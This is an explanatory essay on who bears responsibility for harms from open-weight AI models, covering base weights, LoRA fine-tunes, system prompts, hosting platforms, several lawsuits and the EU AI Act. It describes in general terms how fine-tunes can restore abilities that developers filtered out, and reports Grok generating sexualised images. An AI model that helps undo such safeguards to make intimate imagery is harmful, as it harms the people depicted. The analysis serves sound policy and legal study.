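# Who Is Responsible for What an Open AI Model Does: Weights, Fine-Tunes, System Prompts and Hosting Platforms

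## The layers of an open-model deployment and who controls each

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, are available for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own computers, train it further and build products on it. Examples include Stable Diffusion and Flux, which generate images, and the Llama and gpt-oss families, which generate text. The company Hugging Face hosts over 2 million such models on its website.

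An open model usually involves several parties by the time it reaches the public. One party trains and releases it, another modifies it, someone else builds a website around it, and a platform supplies the storage or the computers. If the website then harms someone, any of these parties might be held responsible, or none. Much of the disagreement about who is responsible concerns who could have foreseen the harm and who could have stopped it. The answers differ between layers, where a layer is a part of the deployment that a distinct party can control.

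### A photo editor built from other people's parts

A hypothetical website lets anyone upload a photograph and edit it by typing an instruction such as "make the sky darker". Its developer assembled it from parts that other people made. One visitor uploads a photograph of a colleague, tells the site to remove the colleague's clothes, and receives a realistic nude. The result is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a term that covers both genuine and synthetic pictures of real, identifiable adults.

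The site starts from base weights, the parameters released by the model's original developer. It could use Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, an image-editing model with 12 billion parameters that runs on consumer hardware and is free for research and non-commercial use. The base weights provide nearly all of the site's abilities, from following a typed instruction to drawing a convincing result, so Black Forest Labs' choices before release matter a great deal. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes those choices for a later family of models. The company filters nude and pornographic pictures and known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of the training data, then trains the model further to suppress abusive outputs. In an outside firm's pre-release tests, the further training cut exploitable weaknesses by 77 to 98 percent. The tests did not measure what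 happens when somebody modifies the weights, which is the next step in building the photo editor.

Black Forest Labs sees little of what happens to a model after release. It can learn who downloaded *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev*, because the download page requires people to share their contact details and accept a licence and a use policy. But *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that steps like these cannot control what people do with a model after the download. The developer then has to rely on indirect signs, such as download counts, the variants that other people publish and the pictures that appear online. Black Forest Labs looks for misuse, sends takedown requests to sites and businesses, and may ban users it catches, but it concedes that nobody can withdraw every copy of a released model.

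Next comes the stranger's contribution. The site's developer wants more lifelike skin and finds a small file that promises it, published under a pseudonym. The file is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and it is a cheap kind of fine-tune (a model made by further training of existing weights). The person who trains a LoRA leaves the base weights frozen and adjusts only a small set of extra numbers, which software then loads on top. Where the base model has a table of weights *W*, the adapted model uses

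*W* + *s* · *BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as *W*, and *s* is a strength setting. If *W* measures 3,000 by 3,000, it holds 9 million numbers. If *B* has sixteen columns and *A* has sixteen rows, together they hold 96,000, about one percent as many. With *s* at 0, the model behaves exactly as it did when its original developer released it, and with *s* at 1, the LoRA has its full effect. A typical LoRA file takes up a couple of hundred megabytes, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide.

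A file this small can still change the output a lot. Suppose this one does improve skin, but also restores the nude anatomy that Black Forest Labs had tried to train out. Making it would have taken little time or computing power. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer can be enough to train a LoRA that depicts a particular person. It also reports almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for depicting identifiable people, with about 15 million downloads in all. Most of the variants are on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The stranger can see a download count and delete the file from its page, but has no view of the photo editor. Deleting the file doesn't affect the copy that the editor already uses.

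A LoRA also does nothing by itself. Mai and colleagues describe a general model that fills in parts of a picture, combined with a LoRA that reproduces one person's likeness. Neither file generates abusive images on its own, but the combination can. This makes it hard to apply any rule that depends on identifying one component as responsible.

The application is the product around the model. It consists of the interface, filters, tools and accounts, and any text added to the user's instruction. The site's developer controls this layer, and chooses the base weights, the LoRA and its strength setting. The developer can also blend several LoRAs, swap one for another or remove them all. Hugging Face documents a way to fuse LoRAs permanently into the base weights and save the result as a new model. Once several are fused together, nobody can separate them again from that file, and the only remedy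 is to reload the original. The developer can keep records of what visitors upload and receive, and can repair a fault almost at once. On Hugging Face's own hosting, for instance, the application rebuilds and restarts after each change to the code, according to its *Spaces Overview*. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open weights, and the licences on its most capable models require their use, but the model runs just as well without them.

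Running a model to produce an output is called inference. A model of this size needs a graphics processor (GPU) for inference, which the site's developer borrows from a platform. The platform can refuse to run a particular model or switch off the whole site, but it does not affect what the picture looks like.

The visitor supplies the photograph and the instruction, and knows who the person in the picture is and whether she agreed, which nobody else involved can easily check. If the visitor downloads the weights and the LoRA and runs them at home, the visitor is application developer, computer owner and user at once, and no one else is in a position to notice what the visitor does.

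### The system prompt in a text chatbot

A chatbot has the same layers as a photo editor, but the system prompt shapes its behavior far more. Suppose a small company builds a companion app on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two language models that OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. Before each conversation, the app inserts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. The prompt might give the chatbot a name and a flirtatious manner and tell it to keep the user talking. Another company could build a tax helpline on the same unmodified weights by writing a different prompt.

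The operator can also use the system prompt to set how long the model reasons before it answers and to turn on tools such as web browsing, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI trained the models to follow "System" messages over "Developer" messages, and both over user messages, when instructions conflict. On a downloaded copy, the app's operator writes both the System and Developer messages, so they count as one system prompt when assigning responsibility.

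OpenAI trained the models to follow its safety policies by default. It cannot see the prompts that operators write, and it acknowledges that after release it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. It chose the title "model card" over "system card" because other parties would build the surrounding systems and decide how to keep them safe. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, without training the model or using special hardware. The prompt does not change the weights, so an investigator who examines only the model file will learn nothing about the flirtatious persona.

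### When one company serves a closed model

People can use a closed model only through channels its developer controls, such as a website or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests). Hawkins and colleagues define an open model as one that a user can run and modify without the developer's oversight.

If a single company ran the photo editor on a closed model, it would train the weights, write the application, operate the computers and hold the visitors' accounts. It could screen a visitor's instruction before the model acted on it, check the picture before the visitor saw it, and suspend the visitor. If it found a weakness in the model, it could correct it for everybody the same day.

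Black Forest Labs both runs hosted services and releases open weights. On its hosted services, it filters sexual and violent content, attaches metadata that marks pictures as AI-generated, and has a reporting relationship with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. People who download the open weights get filters to install and links to the metadata standard, but putting safeguards in place is up to them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

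Several companies can control different layers of a closed-model deployment too. Other businesses build applications on closed models and write their own system prompts, and some closed developers let customers fine-tune. Closed models are also misused, as Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* acknowledges. The guide, which grew out of a 2024 workshop the non-profit held with the code-hosting company GitHub, says closed deployment may simplify accountability, but with the drawback of centralising control and limiting what outsiders can see. Unlike an open developer, a closed developer remains involved in every use of its model.

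### Storing files, running demonstrations and selling inference

People often speak of "the platform" as if it did one thing. Hugging Face does at least three, and its position differs in each.

When a hosting platform acts as a store, people upload weights and LoRAs to a repository, which is a folder with a version history, and others download them. The platform has the file, its description, its download count and whatever base model the uploader declares. It takes no part in what happens on the downloader's computer. If it deletes the file, new downloads from that page stop, but existing copies still work.

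Hugging Face also runs demonstrations called Spaces, which are hosted applications that let visitors try a model in the browser. The site has about 1.5 million of them. A user writes the code, and Hugging Face supplies the machines. Its *Spaces ZeroGPU* guide describes a scheme that lends GPUs to these applications for short bursts. Visitors without an account get two minutes a day, visitors with a free account get five, and paying subscribers get forty and can buy more at a dollar for ten minutes. If the photo editor is a Space of this kind, it generates the nude picture on hardware that Hugging Face provides, and Hugging Face can prevent the next one by stopping the Space. Because visitors can pay for GPU time, the line between a demonstration and a commercial service is not always clear.

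Hugging Face also sells inference through a separate service, *Inference Providers*. An application sends its request to Hugging Face, which forwards it to one of 17 outside companies or to Hugging Face's own inference service. Hugging Face handles the billing and adds no markup to the provider's price. By default, the system picks the fastest available provider, so the developer of the photo editor may not have chosen the company whose computers produced the picture. *Inference Providers* also supports LoRAs.

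Partnership on AI notes that a host that runs models can monitor use much as an application developer can, but a host that only stores them cannot. A host that can monitor use may not do so. When Hugging Face routes requests to other companies, it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days but does not store what the user sent or what came back, according to its *Security & Compliance* page for that service. It makes a similar promise to customers who rent dedicated machines. Customers presumably want these ordinary privacy commitments, but as a result, a platform that ran the model may have no record of the picture even a minute later.

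The table shows the layers of the photo editor. The knowledge column lists what each party could find out, which can be more than it actually looks at.

| Layer | Who controls it | What that party can know | What it can change | What it can stop after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Black Forest Labs | Training data, test results, who accepted the licence | Almost all of the model's abilities, before release | Its own hosted service; no existing copies |
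| Fine-tune (here a LoRA) | The stranger | The LoRA's training pictures, download count | The subjects, styles and abilities that the LoRA adds | New downloads of its file |
| System prompt and application | The site's developer | Uploads, instructions and results, if the site records them | Choice of weights and LoRA, strength, added text, filters, accounts | The whole site, at once |
| Running service | The platform or inference company | Requests as they pass through, then whatever it logs | Which models and applications it will run | Use on its own machines |
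| Repository | Hugging Face or Civitai | Files, descriptions, download counts, complaints | Conditions of access, visibility in search | New downloads from its site |

The power to shape the model is greatest before release, while the parties close to the user have the power to stop a particular misuse. Knowledge is distributed differently from either power, and no party sees the whole chain. One company can also occupy several of the five rows. Hugging Face can occupy two, and Black Forest Labs three if it sells the hosted version. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors. It treats the industry as a network because the same organisation is often a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another.

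### Three bodies of law

Intermediary liability is the set of rules on when a service is legally responsible for its users' material or conduct. These rules mainly rely on safe harbours, which protect a service from liability, often on the condition that it acts once it knows of illegal material. The European Union's Digital Services Act sets this condition for companies that host other people's content. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives broader protection. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, even if the service knew about it. Legislators have since added narrower duties. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, platforms must act within 48 hours on a valid request to remove non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), as Mai and colleagues explain. Most of these rules were developed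 for posts and pictures, and it remains unsettled how far they apply to a file of weights, which contains no viewable pictures but can be used to generate any number of them.

A person injured by a product can claim money from whoever made or supplied it mainly through negligence or product liability. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. In product liability, the claimant must show a defect, which may lie in the design, the manufacture or a missing warning, but often need not prove carelessness. Both are harder to apply to software that its developer gives away and others alter. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) stresses that legal responsibility for a machine's failure is not absolute. It depends on whether someone could foresee the risk and what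 precautions they took, which may differ for each party in a layered deployment.

AI regulation sets duties in advance, such as testing, documentation or labelling, and a public authority enforces them, usually with fines. It seldom gives the injured person anything. The EU's AI Act is the broadest example, but it uses "deployer" in an unusual sense. In everyday usage, the deployer is the party that puts a model into use for others, here the photo editor's developer. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system in a professional capacity. The photo editor's developer would probably count as a provider, and a visitor who edits pictures for private amusement would be neither. Reed and colleagues find the Act's terms unhelpful because they include no separate word for the party in the middle who adapts a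 model to a particular use.

### What it means to be responsible

People who agree on all these facts can still misunderstand one another, because "responsible" has several meanings. It can mean having a duty to prevent harm through testing, filtering, warnings or removal, or a duty to pay compensation afterwards. It can also mean criminal guilt, which usually requires a particular state of mind. Finally, it can mean moral blame, which doesn't depend on breaking a law and which several people can share without any of them being less to blame.

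A party may be responsible in one of these senses and in none of the others. A platform that must remove a picture within 48 hours has a duty to prevent further harm, but may owe the colleague in the photograph nothing for the harm already done. Criminal law divides the parties differently. According to Mai and colleagues, the visitor commits an offence in England and Wales just by making the picture, whereas US federal law punishes distributing it and leaves its creation to the states. England and Wales now also criminalise tools for generating such images, but the offence depends on what the tool is intended for. It could apply to the stranger who published the LoRA if that person meant it for stripping clothes from photographs, but is unlikely to apply to Black Forest Labs.

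One attractive approach is to assign responsibility according to control. *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that open weights spread control across several parties and that duties should be spread the same way: testing for the model's developer, provenance and file integrity for the distributor, permissions and deployment for the product builder, and deliberate misuse for the user. He considers it easier to decide who should answer after harm than what governments should require beforehand. But even the first question seems hard in the case of the photo editor, whose developer had the most control on the day but may not have known what the LoRA could do. Reed and colleagues, drawing on work by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, hold that accountability makes sense only where the same party has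 both knowledge and control. In an open deployment, it can be rare for one party to have both.

People disagree about which layer bears the most responsibility. Some say the developer of the base weights, who created the capability and made the one decision nobody can reverse, which was to release them. Others say whoever fine-tuned the model, because it may not have had the harmful ability before then. A third group says those who write the system prompt and run the application, because they deal with the public and can switch the product off. Views on hosting platforms are also split. Some think the law should shield platforms from liability for other people's models much as it does for other people's posts. Others think platforms should have safety duties of their own, at least where they run the models or know what a file is for.

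## The case for holding the developer of the base weights responsible

The argument for holding the original developer responsible starts with the fact that it acted first. In the photo editor example, Black Forest Labs chose the training pictures, decided which abilities to suppress and put the weights online before the stranger made a LoRA or the site's developer wrote any code. The stranger could restore nude anatomy with little work because Black Forest Labs had already done the harder job of teaching a model how skin, light and bodies look in a photograph.

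Developers could also foresee the misuse. Software for "undressing" people in photographs had been spreading since about 2017, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it reported filtering explicit pictures out of the training data and blocking explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and it did not release the weights. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. It included a licence and a filter for explicit pictures, but anyone who downloaded the model could ignore the licence and disable the filter by editing a line of code. Given OpenAI's precautions, Stability could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseen.

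The last part of the argument draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in 1970 that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The base model's developer can filter a dataset once to keep the model from learning an ability that thousands of application developers would otherwise each have to detect and block. The base model's developer may also be the only party with enough money to compensate victims. The person who made the picture is often a teenager or a relative, and the company behind the app may be anonymous or abroad.

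A developer's ability to pay doesn't show that it did anything wrong, though it gives a claimant a good reason to sue. Not every developer can pay, either. CompVis, a university research group in Munich, did much of the work on the first Stable Diffusion models, and many open models come from academics and hobbyists. The argument from foresight and control is stronger, and it is now before an American court.

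### The class action against xAI and Stability AI

On 16 March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They used pseudonyms and sued on behalf of everyone in the United States in the same position, which they estimated to be at least thousands of people. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that someone one of them knew used an app on his phone to turn ordinary photographs of them, including a school yearbook picture, into sexual images, then traded the images online for pictures of other children. Police arrested him in December 2025.

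The plaintiffs amended the complaint on 14 July 2026, adding two more victims and a second defendant, Stability AI. A woman in Wyoming, Jane Doe 4, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of her at age 11. Jane Doe 5, from Wisconsin, alleges that a classmate's adult relative used Grok on a picture from her eighth-grade graduation. Stability was added because of the original three plaintiffs, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

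The plaintiffs' main allegations are that Stability trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset known to contain CSAM, and that it introduced stronger restrictions but removed them from the next release to win back users who disliked them. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms bringing the case, says this led to a proliferation of apps built on Stability's models that foreseeably enabled child sexual exploitation. Stability told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong", and that it has put robust safeguards in place.

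There is good public evidence that LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, included CSAM, which Stanford researchers reported in December 2023. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that the plaintiffs also allege Stability knew this when it released version 1.0 in August 2022. But that was sixteen months before the Stanford findings, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence to prove knowledge, such as internal messages or earlier warnings. A negligence claim would require less, since the plaintiffs would only have to show that a careful company would have checked the dataset.

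The March complaint contained thirteen claims. Three concern the production, distribution and possession of CSAM and rely on Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child-exploitation crimes sue for damages. Another is that xAI profited from a sex-trafficking venture. Two use California statutes on unfair competition and on the commercial use of a person's likeness. The rest are mostly ordinary injury claims: defective design (under both strict liability and negligence), failure to carry out a safety task xAI had taken on, negligence based on violating a statute, negligent and intentional infliction of emotional distress, and public nuisance. The amended complaint again combines Masha's Law, the trafficking statute and state law, with a separate nationwide class for each company. The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages and an order requiring better safeguards.

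These claims fit the two companies differently. When Grok produces a picture, xAI's own computers make it and send it to the user, so it is at least arguable that xAI produced, possessed and distributed it. Someone who downloads Stable Diffusion can make the same picture without Stability ever holding a copy or learning that it exists. The design and negligence claims look more promising against Stability, because they concern what it did before release.

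Stability will presumably answer that a criminal made the images. In American negligence law, a third party's crime can break the causal link between a careless act and an injury, but it generally does not when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless, as when a landlord leaves a building's front door without a lock. Much will therefore depend on how predictable the misuse was. Both companies may also invoke Section 230, but that law covers information that somebody else provided, and a newly generated picture does not clearly qualify.

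No reported decision yet addresses whether the claims against Stability can proceed. Other suits over Grok are easy to confuse with this one. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a different class action, with a dispute over moving the case to Texas and letting plaintiffs use pseudonyms. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* reports a third suit, filed in August 2026, which alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of a survivor's childhood abuse. Developers of closed models can evidently face claims about training data too.

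### Whose model powered the app

The March and July complaints name different companies as the source of the model in the Tennessee case. In March, the plaintiffs said the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Grok. Police had told one plaintiff's mother that the tool was xAI's. The plaintiffs reasoned that any app using Grok must send its requests to xAI's servers, because xAI had not released the model. xAI had published the weights of two older Grok language models, but not those of its image generator. The plaintiffs pleaded the app's relationship with xAI "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they think are true but cannot yet prove.

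In July, the plaintiffs added that the same app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools".

| Plaintiffs | Alleged perpetrator | Tool named in March 2026 | Tool named in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Does 1, 2 and 3 (Tennessee) | An acquaintance of Jane Doe 1 | A third-party app running on Grok | A third-party app relying on Stability AI's tools |
| Jane Doe 4 (Wyoming) | Her stepfather | Not yet in the case | Grok |
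| Jane Doe 5 (Wisconsin) | A classmate's adult relative | Not yet in the case | Grok |

Both statements could be true, because an app can offer several models or switch between them. If only one is true, the plaintiffs first sued the wrong company over these images, even though the police had the perpetrator's phone.

Which model the app used also changes what the case is about. If it used Grok, xAI ran the model each time and could have refused requests, much as it could on its own website. If it used Stable Diffusion, the app's operator probably ran a copy on rented computers, perhaps after others had modified it. Stability would then be like a company that made a part for someone else's product.

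### When the maker of a part is liable

Under the component-parts doctrine in American product liability law, a company that supplies a part is generally not liable just because another company built that part into a dangerous product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives two exceptions. The supplier can be liable if the part was defective and the defect caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

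The rule exists because a part may have thousands of uses, and its maker cannot be expected to study them all. In the 1990s, after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, people injured by the implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996 because Teflon was not defective in itself and DuPont had not designed the implants. The patients were left without a solvent defendant, but the court did not treat that as a reason to make DuPont pay.

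A developer of open weights has a weaker claim than DuPont, in some respects, to be treated as a supplier of raw materials. Its base model does have countless harmless uses, and somebody else decided to make a "nudify" app from it. In a 1998 case over silicone breast implants, a California appeals court protected suppliers of raw materials under four conditions: the material was not inherently dangerous, the buyer was sophisticated, the manufacturer substantially changed the material, and the supplier had little to do with the final product. Stability had little to do with most apps, but it released the weights to everyone, sophisticated or not. An app maker may also not need to change the model substantially, adding little more than a button and a payment page.

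The Tennessee plaintiffs' best route is probably the first exception, that the model was defective in itself. In many American states, a claimant who alleges a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The plaintiffs can point to Stability's own Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was more heavily filtered. Stability can reply that many users rejected version 2.0, which suggests that it was also worse for legitimate purposes. The court would then need to know why they rejected it.

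It is also unclear whether strict product liability applies to open weights at all. Courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods sold by businesses, and weights that anyone can download for free are neither physical nor sold. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is arguably still distributing it commercially, but a student who uploads one for fun probably is not.

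### Google and the Character.AI case

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of the second exception. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and also Google, where the developer's founders had worked on language models before starting the company.

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let Garcia's claim that Google was a component manufacturer proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, Google had argued that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app or shown that Google was substantially involved in integrating one. The court found her allegations sufficient, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, lists the ones it relied on. Garcia alleged that people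 at Google had invented and first built the underlying model, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that it gave Character Technologies access to its cloud computing infrastructure. She also alleged that integrating the model made the app defective and caused her son's death. The court called Google's alleged role a "considerable level of involvement", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

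The ruling is narrow because, on a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Google told ABC7 News that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was right.

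*Garcia* is also a poor match for an ordinary open release. Google allegedly partnered with one company and supplied it with computing power. A developer who posts weights online may never learn which companies use them, let alone help design their products. Under *Garcia*, such a developer could still become responsible by working closely on an application, for example by fine-tuning the model for a customer and running it on its own machines. Publishing the weights with some general instructions would not seem to be enough.

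### Getty Images v. Stability AI in England

An English judge has come closer to saying that the developer of a model is responsible for its output. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability over copyright and trade marks. Some of the pictures Stable Diffusion generated carried distorted copies of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock print on their photographs. Stability argued that the user who typed the prompt was responsible for the result.

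Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument in November 2025. Stability had trained the model and could have kept watermarked pictures out of the training data, and users had no control over whether a watermark appeared. She found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks, though only in a few historic examples.

Her ruling also distinguished between ways of obtaining the model. For the 1.x versions, she limited the findings of infringement to cases where people had used Stability's own services, the DreamStudio website and its developer platform. She did not hold Stability responsible for the outputs of copies downloaded from repositories where CompVis and another company, Runway, had published the weights. Her finding on version 2.1, which Stability had published itself, had no such limit. When several organizations contribute to a model, it can therefore matter a good deal which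 of them publishes the weights.

The judgment does not make developers responsible for outputs in general. Users don't ask for a smudged watermark. It appears because of the training data, and only the developer can do much to prevent it. By contrast, a visitor who asks the photo editor for a nude picture of a colleague wants that result, and may get it only because a LoRA restored an ability that the developer had tried to remove. The judge's reasoning fits this case much less well, unless the developer's own training data taught the model to make such pictures.

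Getty lost its main remaining copyright claim. It had argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had unlawfully imported it into Britain. The judge held that the weights were not a copy, because they do not store or reproduce the training images. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. If courts reasoned the same way about CSAM, weights trained on it would not themselves be CSAM, although a developer could still have been careless in training on it.

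Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It is suing Stability over training in a California court, where a judge allowed most of its claims to proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

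The EU's AI Act places duties on the original developer whether or not any harm has occurred. These duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and which others can build into many kinds of product. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

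Article 53 requires these providers to:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, on the theory that an open release already makes the model transparent. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption seems odd from the perspective of the photo editor's developer, who would benefit most from the second duty. Inspecting the weights doesn't reveal what the model learned from or how it behaved in tests.

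The exemption is narrower than the everyday meaning of "open". The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, and the weights, architecture and usage information must be public. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, according to the Commission's guidelines. *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* has a non-commercial licence, so if it is a general-purpose model, Black Forest Labs owes all four duties. Meta's Llama licences, which require very large companies to get separate permission, would probably not qualify either.

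The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties come closest to making a developer responsible for what others might do with the weights. Anyone else who modifies a model using enough computing power can also become a provider.

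But the thresholds depend on how much computation was used in training, and a model can generate intimate imagery without much of it. CompVis reported that training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, that is roughly 5 × 10²² operations, about half the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model and about 1/200 of the threshold for systemic risk. The developers of the image models most useful for abuse may therefore have few or no duties under these articles.

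### Whether choices made before release still matter afterwards

The obvious objection is that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. Other people can restore whatever Black Forest Labs removes from a model. If that always took just twenty training images and 15 minutes, it would make little sense to blame a developer for not removing it.

Recent research on filtering training data gives developers a better safeguard than they had a few years ago, which makes it harder to excuse those who do nothing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering some of the training data to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtering used less than one percent of the total computing power and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered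 models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

How well this carries over to pictures is uncertain. Knowledge of biological weapons consists of many facts, which take a lot of text to teach, but nude anatomy may be easier to learn for a model that already draws people well. Kamachee and colleagues accept that a filtered image model can always learn to make explicit pictures with enough fine-tuning, but argue that the extra work deters many people.

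What a developer filters also matters. Removing known CSAM from the training data isn't enough to stop a model from generating it if the model still learns about children from some pictures and about sex from others, because it can combine the two. The Tennessee plaintiffs allege that no one can stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from making them of children. If they are right, a developer who wants to prevent CSAM has to exclude adult pornography as well, or at least keep images of children out of the training data. Either choice would rule out some legitimate uses.

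Stable Diffusion is the closest thing to a natural experiment. The 1.x models, released from August 2022, were trained on web images with little filtering. For version 2.0, released that November, Stability used an automated filter to remove adult content from the training data. Users complained, and some called it censorship. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each generation on Civitai and noted which were tagged for sexually explicit content. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

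| Generation | Filtering of adult content | Explicit variants | Explicit variants per non-explicit one | Explicit share of all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | Little | 37,075 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (2022) | Automated filter | 186 | 0.20 | 17% |
| SDXL (2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | 41% |

The number of explicit variants fell by more than 99 percent between the first generation and the second, but the number of other variants fell by almost as much, from about 76,000 to about 900. People hardly used version 2 for anything, so the explicit share is a fairer measure of the effect of filtering. That share fell by half, which is still a substantial change, although Kamachee and colleagues note that differences in the models' architecture or in users' preferences may explain part of it.

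Most users who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, because nobody could withdraw it. Stability's careless first release therefore made its more careful second one less effective. Those who blame the developer have reason here to judge the decision to release version 1 severely. The episode is also discouraging for a company deciding what to do now, since a safer model may reduce harm only if people choose to use it.

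Stability is also accused of putting profit before safety, but its public explanation in December 2022 was more innocent. When it released version 2.1 with a looser filter, two weeks after version 2.0, it said the original filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them. It also said the new filter still removed adult content. Stability did not disclose how it treated adult content for SDXL, so Kamachee and colleagues inferred from the way people used the model that Stability had returned to explicit training data. The inference is reasonable, but the court may get to see Stability's records.

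Evidence from video generators is more mixed. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models by how often they came up in searches of explicit and non-explicit online communities. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40 percent of the results in the explicit Reddit communities and 16 percent in the others. Yet Alibaba was one of the few developers to report filtering explicit material, in a single sentence of its technical report. Mochi 1, whose developer reported no safeguards, hardly appeared in the explicit communities. A developer's statements about safety are evidently a poor guide to how people will use its model. The researchers also measured explicit content in general, most of which may not depict real people.

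None of the ten developers reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to produce explicit content. That omission is hard to defend, because fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people want open weights, and developers can test for this without controlling what happens after release.

Some defenders of open release argue that one developer's restraint achieves little while other capable models are available. Kamachee and colleagues reply that people tend to use whatever is newest and easiest, so each safer release can still reduce harm. The figures for version 2 suggest that this is too optimistic when an older, less restricted model is good enough. Their argument is more plausible for video, where models are improving quickly and people have reasons to abandon old ones.

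Developers that keep their weights closed can be careless too. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to research that Kamachee and colleagues cite, although xAI controlled the model, the application and the servers. xAI could have stopped this at any time, an option Stability did not have with Stable Diffusion once it had released the weights. It is fair to judge an open developer by what it did before release. One that filtered its data, tested how easily others could undo the filtering and published the results would have a good defence against being called careless, even if someone else later put back what it had removed.

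## The case for holding those who fine-tune a model responsible

In the photo editor example, Black Forest Labs tried to train nude anatomy out of its model, and someone outside the company made a LoRA that put it back. In such cases, an old principle of product law holds that whoever changes a product and releases the changed version should be responsible for the change, so a garage that fits a faulty brake can't blame the carmaker when the brake fails.

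The European Commission applies the principle in its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules. Important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product, and whoever made the changes then takes on a manufacturer's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, reduces this to the rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it calls for new safeguards because it goes beyond the risks the manufacturer first assessed, adds a danger or worsens an existing one.

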